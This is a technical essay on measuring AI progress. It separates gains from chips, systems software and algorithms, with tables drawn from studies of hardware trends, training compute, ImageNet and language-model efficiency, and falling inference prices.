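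As with FlashAttention, a whole training run benefits more when contexts are long. With 2,048-token contexts, the run of the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier would be barely shorter even if attention took no time, but with 32,768-token contexts, a sevenfold speed-up in attention could save a lot of time.

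## How is hardware progress measured, and which gains does it already include?

Better hardware raises P, a chip's peak throughput, or lowers r, the price of using the chip for a second. Analysts measure hardware progress in several ways, which give quite different growth rates. Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, and "Moore's law" usually refers to its steady growth. Peak FLOP/s per chip measures how much arithmetic those transistors can do per second. Dividing the peak by the chip's price or power draw gives FLOP/s per dollar or per watt. Rental price is what a customer pays to use a chip for an hour.

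### Growth rates by yardstick

Most of the estimates in use come from Epoch AI. The newest appear in its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and *Trends in AI* (2026). The bottom five rows of the table come from its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 chips released since 2010, and the 16-bit row comes from its page on peak performance. The last column extends each rate over ten years.

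| Yardstick | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip, since 2015 | 60% | 110× |
| Performance per dollar, chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 54× |
| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 16× |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | 29–40% | 13–29× |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 36% | 22× |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 39% | 27× |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per chip | 35% | 20× |
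| Transistors per chip | 27% | 11× |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per watt | 26% | 10× |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 19% | 6× |

Transistor counts have grown slightly faster than density, because chips also became a little larger. Throughput at a fixed precision has grown faster than transistor counts. Clock speeds hardly changed, so designers must have got more arithmetic out of each transistor.

Performance per watt is given as a range because the 2026 overview's figures are inconsistent. The overview reports growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year means doubling in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, an earlier estimate by Rahman, gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2 years.

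The throughput figures are peak values from specification sheets, so they exclude systems gains. They also leave out memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic. However, peak throughput can understate progress in running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

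### The jump from tensor cores and shorter formats

Growth rates measured at a fixed precision leave out the large one-time gain from switching to tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI compared performance trends for these with the trend for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and found that chips were, on average, 6 times as fast in TF32 (a 19-bit format for tensor cores), 11 times as fast in 16-bit on tensor cores, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. At 36% a year, an 11-fold gain at a fixed precision would take nearly eight years.

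The H100's peak speed is 67 teraFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 130 in ordinary 16-bit and 990 in 16-bit on tensor cores. Halving the bits doubles the speed, and tensor cores multiply it by about another 7.5. On a log scale, tensor cores account for about three-quarters of the jump from 67 to 990, and using fewer bits accounts for the rest. The tensor-core share is fairly clearly a chip gain, because tensor cores also run TF32, which keeps the range of a 32-bit number, at about 7 times the ordinary 32-bit rate. Only the gain from using fewer bits raises the question of joint credit that comes with low-precision training.

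Epoch AI credits these features with about half of the overall improvement since they appeared. Its newer estimate of 60% growth a year per chip seems to include their effect. Compared with 36% a year at a fixed precision, that estimate would mean the features contribute about a third of the growth.

A developer can switch to 16-bit tensor cores only once, and according to Epoch AI, chipmakers had already made most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025.

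### What a dollar buys

The 49% in the table is an average over the chips that companies bought, weighted by spending. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

To compare formats fairly, this series multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 gets the same score for 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second as for 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. A shorter format improves the score only if it raises speed by a larger factor than it cuts the number of bits. The GB300's 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak, with a quarter of the bits, so its score is 1.5 times as high in 4-bit as in 16-bit. The GB300 made up over half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Scoring it in 16-bit would reduce the rise in performance per dollar since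 early 2023 from about 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold.

Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying the chip. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes NVIDIA's profit margin.

Earlier estimates were lower, such as the figure of around 30% a year in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). The choice of hardware growth rate affects estimates of algorithmic progress, because some studies obtain those by dividing out hardware gains. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) divided the fall in the price of running open models by Rahman's hardware trend and attributed the remaining factor, about 3× a year, to algorithms. Dividing by 49% growth instead would leave about 2.6×. Chips bought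 in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and dividing by that increase would leave only 2×, which is probably too low because companies that run models also use older chips.

### Purchase price and rental price

Series based on purchase prices differ in which costs they include. The 49% estimate covers only the chip or module, while an older Epoch AI series divided the price of a whole eight-chip server by eight. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings.

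Rental prices include those running costs, but they also move with demand. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year had risen 40% by early 2026. For a developer who rents, r therefore rose 40% and the same run cost 40% more, so hardware got worse by this measure even though the chip had not changed. By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's purchase price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

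The trend also varies with the age of the chip. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the median advertised price per chip-hour for fixed groups of chips:

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The rise in the first row probably overstates the increase for any one chip, because the row covers chips ranging from consumer graphics cards to the B300, and the mix on offer changes from month to month.

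### A thousandfold gain, broken down

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken down the company's gains in single-chip inference, the work of running a trained model. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012, with a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, with 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, with 20,000 trillion.

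| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share in logarithms | K20X to B200 | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

Number format contributes so much because circuits for shorter numbers are far smaller. With the same manufacturing process, an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up about 1/27 of the area of a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and uses about 1/18 of the energy.

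Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules. The arithmetic in a simple multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, about 5% of the total. A tensor-core instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same overhead, which raises arithmetic's share to 79%.

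Process technology means manufacturing with smaller transistors. Between the K20X and the H100, it moved from the 28-nanometre generation to the 5-nanometre one. Dally credits this with a factor of only 2.5, which is probably closer to the improvement in speed and energy use for a given operation. It can't be the growth in the number of transistors per chip, which is about 11-fold over a decade at Epoch AI's rate.

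Most of the thousandfold gain therefore came from doing simpler arithmetic with less overhead. This doesn't show that better design alone could have made a 28-nanometre chip 400 times faster, because tensor cores take up transistors and far fewer transistors would have fit on a chip made with the older process. The breakdown attributes gains to design that also needed more transistors, much as low-precision training needs both a chip that supports it and a method that makes it work.

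The gain is also much smaller for training, because ordinary training can't use sparsity, and training in 8-bit or 4-bit formats requires special methods. In 16-bit without sparsity, the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X was in 32-bit, and the B200 is about 570 times as fast. Energy efficiency has also risen less than speed. Dally puts the gains by 2024 at 1,250-fold for efficiency and 5,000-fold for speed, and the remaining factor of 4 presumably reflects higher power draw.

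### Traps in specification sheets

A peak that counts on skippable zeros is called sparse, and one that doesn't is called dense. The sparse figure is twice the dense one and often the more prominent. Dally's chart uses sparse peaks for recent chips and changes format between generations:

| Chip | 16-bit dense peak (teraFLOP/s) | Peak in Dally's chart (trillion operations/s) | Basis of the chart's figure |
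|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparse |
| H100 | 989 | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse |
| B200 | 2,250 | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse |

The chart shows a fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200, but the dense 16-bit peak rose only 2.3-fold. The B200 also joins two full-size pieces of silicon, so the gain per piece was about 1.14×. Even the B200's dense 4-bit peak is 9,000 according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, less than half the chart's 20,000.

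Specialists can also mix dense and sparse figures. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but its own data list peaks of 2,000 trillion and 67 trillion operations per second, a ratio of 30. The ratio of 59 matches NVIDIA's sparse 8-bit peak of 3,958 trillion divided by the same 67 trillion.

Following one number format over time doesn't fully solve the problem, because chipmakers drop formats that their customers no longer need, and a trend line for such a format would show hardware getting worse. The B200 is slightly slower than the H100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its successor, Blackwell Ultra, has 96% lower peak throughput with 8-bit integers, but a higher 4-bit peak.

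Figures with the same label can also come from different computing units. In Epoch AI's data for 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's figure excludes tensor cores and the B200's includes them, so the B200 looks 17 times as fast as the H100. The 32-bit trend gives almost the same growth rate, which suggests that such mismatches haven't distorted the 36% estimate much.

Gains in computation per dollar can also include gains from switching to a lower-precision number format. According to Epoch AI, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 but does 17 times as much computation per dollar. The H100 is therefore about 100 times as fast, which is roughly the ratio of its 16-bit tensor-core peak to the P100's ordinary 32-bit peak. If both chips are compared at 16-bit precision, the H100 is about 50 times as fast and does about 8 times as much computation per dollar.

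### Two estimates of a run's compute

Studies of algorithmic progress also need each model's training compute, F. Developers often don't publish it, so analysts estimate it either from the model, as 6 × parameters × tokens, or from the hardware, as chips × time × peak throughput per chip × an assumed utilization.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute can be estimated from its parameters and training tokens or from its chip-hours. Its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Its 2.66 million chip-hours, at a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 40%, give 3.8 × 10^24, which is 15% higher. Assuming 30% or 50% utilization would change the second estimate to 2.8 or 4.7 × 10^24. Much of the run used 8-bit arithmetic, and using the 8-bit peak with the same 40% utilization would give 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the first estimate.

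Estimating training FLOP as 6 × parameters × tokens gives the same result for any chip, kernel or precision. The estimate therefore excludes throughput gains, and comparing it between models that reach the same loss isolates the FLOP-efficiency gain. However, it misses savings in the core attention computation, which the factor of 6 doesn't include.

The hardware estimate includes chip gains because it uses each chip's peak throughput. It misses systems gains if the analyst assumes a fixed utilization. For example, if better software raises utilization from 40% to 50%, the same training takes 20% less time, and an analyst who still assumes 40% will conclude that it took 20% fewer FLOPs. The systems gain will then look like a FLOP-efficiency gain of 1.25×. Similarly, if 8-bit arithmetic makes a run 1.5 times as fast but the analyst uses the 16-bit peak and the old utilization, the run will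 seem to need a third fewer FLOPs.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018 into three main parts:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| More FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6×, below the measured growth of 4.2× a year, because the data for many models are incomplete. Epoch AI left out utilization, which it could estimate for only 22 models. Among those models, utilization grew about 1.1× a year, and the interval around that estimate includes zero growth.

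Better chips contributed 1.4× a year measured from 2018 but 1.6× measured from 2017, perhaps because the earlier start includes more of the move to 16-bit tensor cores. The lower figure is close to the 1.36× a year that chips gained at a fixed precision.

Another way to divide the growth in training compute is between spending and compute per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5× a year. Compute per dollar must therefore have grown about 1.4× a year, which accounts for 22% of the growth in compute on a log scale. Higher spending accounts for the other 78%.

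Longer training runs may soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, and that runs longer than nine months make little economic sense. If run length stopped growing, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year, unless developers added chips faster.

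## How do trend studies divide credit between hardware and algorithms?

Trend studies hold a model's quality fixed and track how much compute or money it takes to reach that quality from year to year. Some measure the FLOPs required, which throughput gains don't affect. Others measure the cost in dollars, which every kind of gain can reduce, and then divide out an estimate of hardware progress. Researchers call both results algorithmic progress, but the dollar-based figure also includes systems gains and anything else left out of the hardware estimate.

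### Counting FLOPs to a fixed accuracy

In some older fields, researchers separated hardware gains from software gains by running old and new programs on the same machine. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites one such comparison, of programs that solve mixed-integer optimization problems. The programs' speed doubled every 13 months and rose nearly 700,000× over 21 years, while Moore's law gave about 1,500×. Because the comparison measured time, the software gain includes faster code as well as fewer operations.

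For neural networks, Hernandez and Brown counted FLOPs instead. They fixed quality at the level of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current interest in neural networks in 2012. For 79.1% of the test images in the ImageNet collection, the correct label is among AlexNet's five best guesses. They trained newer public architectures until each one matched that accuracy, and calculated

compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

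where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Model | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOPs per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many FLOPs per image as AlexNet but matched its accuracy in one-eleventh as many epochs. By 2019, EfficientNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer training FLOPs, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

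Hernandez and Brown compare the 44× gain from algorithms with an 11× gain from hardware. They calculated the 11× from Moore's law, assuming one doubling every two years for seven years, rather than measuring it. Actual chips improved more if the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic counts. NVIDIA's K20X of 2012 had a 32-bit peak of 3.94 teraFLOP/s, and its V100, still in wide use in 2019, had a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, or 32 times as much. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain if hardware improved 11× and 52% if it improved 32×.

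The 44× figure also depends on details of the experiment. A smoother learning-rate schedule often made the newer models look 2 to 4 times more efficient. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×.

Hernandez and Brown leave out gains from lower precision, higher utilization and better kernels, and list these omissions among the reasons 44× might be too low. The figure is too low as a measure of how much cheaper training became, but excluding these gains is right when measuring FLOP efficiency. On the same chips, training time may even have fallen by less than 44×, because the depthwise convolutions in ShuffleNet and EfficientNet cut FLOPs much more than data movement.

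### The same task in dollars

DAWNBench, a public contest, recorded the cost of training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet. The first entry cost $2,323, and within a year of the contest's announcement the best one cost $12.60, a 184-fold reduction. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold over about four years.

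They attribute the difference to better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization, all of which lower the cost without changing the FLOP count. Even if the whole tenfold FLOP saving had taken place during the contest, these other factors would have had to reduce the cost by another 18×, which is 56% of the total reduction on a log scale.

The true share of those factors was probably larger. At Hernandez and Brown's rates, a year of algorithmic progress yields about 1.6× and a year of Moore's law 1.4×, for a combined 2.3×, which leaves a factor of 80. So large a remainder in so short a time suggests that the first entry fell far short of what known methods could achieve. Such a contest measures how quickly engineers adopt existing methods as well as how quickly they invent new ones.

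### Multiplying the two trends

Hernandez and Brown also estimated the growth in effective compute for the largest training runs. OpenAI had earlier found that the compute in such runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Through 2018, the best measured FLOP-efficiency gain was ShuffleNet's 25×, so effective compute grew 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million-fold. They then divided the 300,000 between Moore's law and a remainder that they label money and parallelization. Over six years, Moore's law gives a factor of 8:

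| Source | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP efficiency | 25× | 20% |
| Moore's law | 8× | 13% |
| Money and parallelization | 37,500× | 67% |

The last row, for money and parallelization, is a residual, so it also includes any throughput gain beyond Moore's law, which is fixed at one doubling every two years. Tensor cores, 16-bit arithmetic and better kernels all contributed to throughput by letting developers carry out more FLOPs for the same money.

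The 25× comes from a single task, and Hernandez and Brown think it understates algorithmic progress. In machine translation, they calculate that the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times fewer FLOPs. A more basic problem is that the measurement starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They suggest that the methods behind a new capability may improve efficiency by 100× or more, but nobody observes this gain because nobody scales up the old method to match. For this reason they don't say whether hardware or algorithms contributed more.

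### Fitting a trend to published results

Rather than train old and new models again, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the ImageNet results that developers had published. This let them use far more models, each at the scale its developers chose. Their formula is

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(FLOPs)

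σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of FLOPs. The ratio of the two coefficients gives the rate of progress. One year raises C by 0.159, and so does an increase of 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03 in ln(FLOPs), which is a factor of 2.8. The compute needed for a given accuracy therefore halves about every 8 months. Averaged over resampled versions of the data, the estimate is 9 months, with a 95% interval from under 4 months to about 25.

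Halving the required compute every 9 months gives a gain of more than 600× over seven years, compared with the 44× from Hernandez and Brown. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target and progress looks faster for harder ones, but this can't account for much of the gap. In their own model, the halving time is still 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and it becomes much shorter only near the top, reaching 0.67 months at 88%.

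Their other explanation is that their method captures gains from better software, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN kernel library, which benefits old and new models alike when they are retrained today. But their formula relates accuracy to FLOPs, and a better library makes a chip perform the same FLOPs faster without changing the resulting accuracy.

Software can affect the result only through how they estimated compute. They mainly counted operations, but they also describe estimating compute from training time and an assumed utilization, often 30%, which can make a systems gain look like a FLOP-efficiency gain. It is unclear how many entries this affects, but it is an error in the FLOP count, so it wouldn't make the longer list of gains correct. The gap between the studies may be mostly noise, since a halving time of 16 months lies well inside the interval.

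### From images to text

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They held perplexity fixed on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and let each parameter and each token become more useful over time:

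loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t), D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. Ho and colleagues call this an augmented scaling law. Because compute is about 6ND, better algorithms make effective compute grow at a rate of g_N + g_D.

The fitted values are g_N = 0.06 and g_D = 0.90. Their sum is 0.96 a year, so the compute needed for a given perplexity halves every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or a little under 9 months. The median halving time over resampled data is 8.4 months. Nearly all the estimated progress is in the use of data, but the formula can't distinguish between methods that learn more from the same text and text that is better to learn from. Neither g_N nor g_D differs reliably from zero by itself. When resampling makes one larger, the other gets smaller, so the data constrain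 only their sum.

Even the sum is uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Small differences in the rate become very large after nine years:

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3× | 17 million× |
| 8.4 months | 2.7× | 7,400× |
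| 14.3 months | 1.8× | 190× |
| 22 months | 1.5× | 30× |

The paper's figure of 22,000× is based on a somewhat shorter halving time, taken from its ten best-fitting formulas. Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×, so the total is an extrapolation. More direct comparisons track the compute of successive models with about the same perplexity as a well-known model. These give halving times of 6, 7 and 15 months, depending on the reference model.

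The FLOP count is calculated from parameters and tokens, so chip gains, systems gains and lower precision don't directly affect the result. They can affect it indirectly through context length. A model that sees more preceding text predicts the next token better, and rough calculations by Ho and colleagues suggest that the reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Longer contexts add computation mainly in attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out, so the improvement appears to need no extra compute. Kernels such as FlashAttention made long contexts practical, so some of what the formula records as FLOP efficiency may be a systems gain that developers used to lengthen the context.

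### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A halving time measures how fast algorithms improved, but not how much of the improvement between two particular models came from algorithms. That share depends on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose a model's error is 40%. More compute alone would lower it to 25%, a better algorithm alone to 32%, and both together to 20%. The algorithm then accounts for 8 points of the drop if it is added first, but only 5 if compute is added first.

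| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 15 points | 5 points |
| Algorithm first | 12 points | 8 points |
| Average | 13.5 points (68%) | 6.5 points (32%) |

The averages are the Shapley values. Erdil and Besiroglu and Ho and colleagues calculate them from their fitted formulas, with more factors and so more possible orders. "Scaling" in this table combines compute and data for images, and parameters and data for text:

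| Study | Change | Algorithms | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 58% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 75% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 41% | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 7% | 93% |

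The share for algorithms tends to fall when the comparison starts or ends later. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because spending on compute accelerated, since they see no sign that algorithms improved more slowly after the transformer appeared. The low share in the last row is compatible with fast algorithmic progress, because developers enormously increased the size of their models in the few years between the transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

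The share of progress credited to algorithms depends more on which models are compared than on the averaging method. Comparing AlexNet with ResNeXt-101 gives algorithms a large share (71%), while starting with the first transformers gives them a small one.

### What "compute" contains

Ho and colleagues conclude that compute contributed more than algorithms. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, physical training compute grew about a million-fold and FLOP efficiency grew 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

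The million-fold growth in training compute includes gains from better chips, from buying more of them, and from running them for longer. It also includes systems gains, since higher utilization means more FLOPs from the same chips. This is therefore not strictly a comparison of hardware with algorithms, though readers can easily take it as one.

Epoch AI's hardware data allow a rough separation of hardware gains from algorithmic gains. At a fixed 32-bit precision, FLOP/s per dollar grew 39% a year, or 19-fold over nine years. Moving to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores made chips about 11 times faster still. Crediting all of that speedup to hardware as well gives an upper estimate of about 210-fold for the hardware gain.

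| Source of growth, 2014–2023 | Share, 32-bit hardware trend | Share, with the 16-bit switch counted as hardware |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP efficiency | 42% | 42% |
| Better or cheaper chips | 12% | 23% |
| Spending, utilization and everything else | 46% | 35% |

On either assumption, algorithms contributed more than chips but less than compute as a whole. In the narrower version, chips account for about a fifth of the growth in physical compute, close to the 22% that Epoch AI's figures imply for the years since 2020.

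The 16-bit column credits chips with the whole benefit of switching to 16-bit precision, which also required new training methods. Splitting that benefit would move several percentage points from chips to algorithms. The uncertainty in the estimated 22,000-fold rise in FLOP efficiency matters more. If FLOP efficiency had risen only 190-fold, its share would be about 28%, still above the 15% for chips at fixed precision but roughly equal to their share with the 16-bit switch.

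### The selection-bias objection

Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) questions whether published results can reveal the rate at all. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the growth rate of effective data is a ratio:

g_D = (yearly improvement at fixed data) / β

The exponent β describes how much extra data helps when the method stays the same, but Ho and colleagues have to infer it from models that differ in both data and method. If developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the estimate of β will include some of the benefit of those methods, making it too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. Both errors reverse if developers with small datasets are unusually good at using them.

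Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed don't have this problem. Whitfill compares the β of about 0.04 from published results with the much higher values from such experiments. The *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* gives a factor of about nine as a first estimate of the overstatement.

The factor applies to the yearly rate of growth, and nearly all of the estimated progress is in g_D. If the whole rate were nine times slower, compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. Algorithms would then improve by about 12% a year, well below the 39% growth in FLOP/s per dollar, and the chips' share in the split above would become larger than the algorithms' share.

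The ninefold figure is probably too high, because the experiments and the published results use different formulas. DeepMind's formula includes an irreducible loss, or floor, while the preferred version in *Algorithmic progress in language models* sets it to zero. Loss curves flatten as models improve, and a formula without a floor can reproduce this only with a small exponent. Kaplan and colleagues controlled the training method and also fitted curves without a floor. They found that loss scales as compute to the power of about −0.048, almost exactly the exponent that the published results imply. A small exponent therefore doesn't by itself show selection bias.

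That reply is also incomplete, because Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added a floor. They acknowledge that developers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. The result therefore depends heavily on an exponent that the published models can't determine well. The formula also assumes that a year of progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found scale-dependent gains in their own training experiments.

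### Starting from prices and dividing out hardware

Developers of recent leading models rarely publish parameter counts or training data, so FLOP-based studies have less and less information to work with. Prices are public, but they are for running a trained model, so they don't measure progress in training directly.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculate the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens a model uses by the price per token. They estimate how fast this price fell for a given score, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

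| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after dividing out hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× a year | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× a year | 4.7× | 3.3× |

Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the first two columns as an effect of shrinking profit margins. The difference is about 1.2× for GPQA-Diamond and 2.5× for AIME.

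The last column, which they attribute to algorithms, depends on the hardware divisor. They take Rahman's estimate to mean that costs fall 30% a year, so they divide by 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. Rahman's title describes performance per dollar rising by 30%, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would leave 3.5× for GPQA-Diamond. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49%, the remainder is 3.1×. Dividing by the 91% rise for chips bought in 2025 leaves 2.4×. (The figures of 2.6× and 2× given earlier for these last two cases assumed that the original divisor was 1.3, so they are too low.)

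The choice of models makes a bigger difference. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open model, the price for a given GPQA-Diamond score falls by only 1.2× a year. Dividing out hardware leaves 0.85×, which would mean algorithms got worse. The researchers suggest that many developers were optimizing for something else, such as speed or other abilities. Even the main estimate of 3.2× has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

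### What the residual contains

Gundlach and colleagues describe the remaining 3× as a reduction in the operations needed for a task. Some of it surely is, since mixture-of-experts models use fewer FLOPs per token, and better data or distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) lets smaller models reach the same score.

Dividing a price by a hardware trend leaves a residual that includes everything the trend doesn't cover. Better kernels and larger batches serve more tokens per chip without reducing the FLOPs per token, so these systems gains end up in the residual. Gains from running a model in 8-bit or 4-bit precision also end up there, to the extent that the hardware trend holds precision fixed.

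Some chip gains also remain in the share credited to algorithms, because price-performance leaves out memory and communication between chips. The growth rates that Epoch AI reports for agent capacity and for 8-bit computing capacity differ by a factor of almost 1.8, and a price study that used the slower series would attribute that difference to algorithms. This correction is large enough to matter, but it can't be applied directly to the 3× because the two figures cover different periods.

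The residual can even include additional training compute. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would minimize the training compute for a given score, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The price of that score then falls even though F for training has risen, so the 3× does not measure a FLOP-efficiency gain in pretraining.

### A thirteenfold fall each year

Epoch AI's newer estimate is much higher than the hardware-adjusted 3×, partly because it includes changes in hardware and profit margins. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis, which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. The price falls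 7 to 10× a year for games and 16 to 19× for mathematics.

In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

Roodman and Bye don't divide the fall in price between hardware and algorithms. Chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so dividing the yearly 13× fall by 1.49 would leave 8.7×, and hardware would account for only 16% of the fall on a log scale. The other 84% shouldn't be assigned to algorithms, because the rate depends on how new a level of performance is. The price falls 75× a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

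If that is right, the later rate better reflects technical progress. Dividing 4.7× by 1.49 leaves 3.2×, which matches the result for open models in *The Price of Progress*. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies remove profit margins in different ways, one by using open models and the other by using the later rate, after competition has reduced margins. But the match may be partly luck, and both figures still include the systems gains and extra training described above.

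### When prices barely fall

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds much slower price declines in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu first follows the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and finds that prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. This method ignores new models, which account for most of the improvement in this market. After adjusting for quality with benchmark scores, Zhu finds that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of 2.1.

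That is far from 13×. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index reflects prices across the market, including models that are poor value. In *The Price of Progress*, including all models likewise cut the rate by about half or more. Dividing Zhu's 2.1× by 1.49 leaves only 1.4× a year for everything other than hardware.

The quality adjustment is also fragile. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated rate changed by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't measure.

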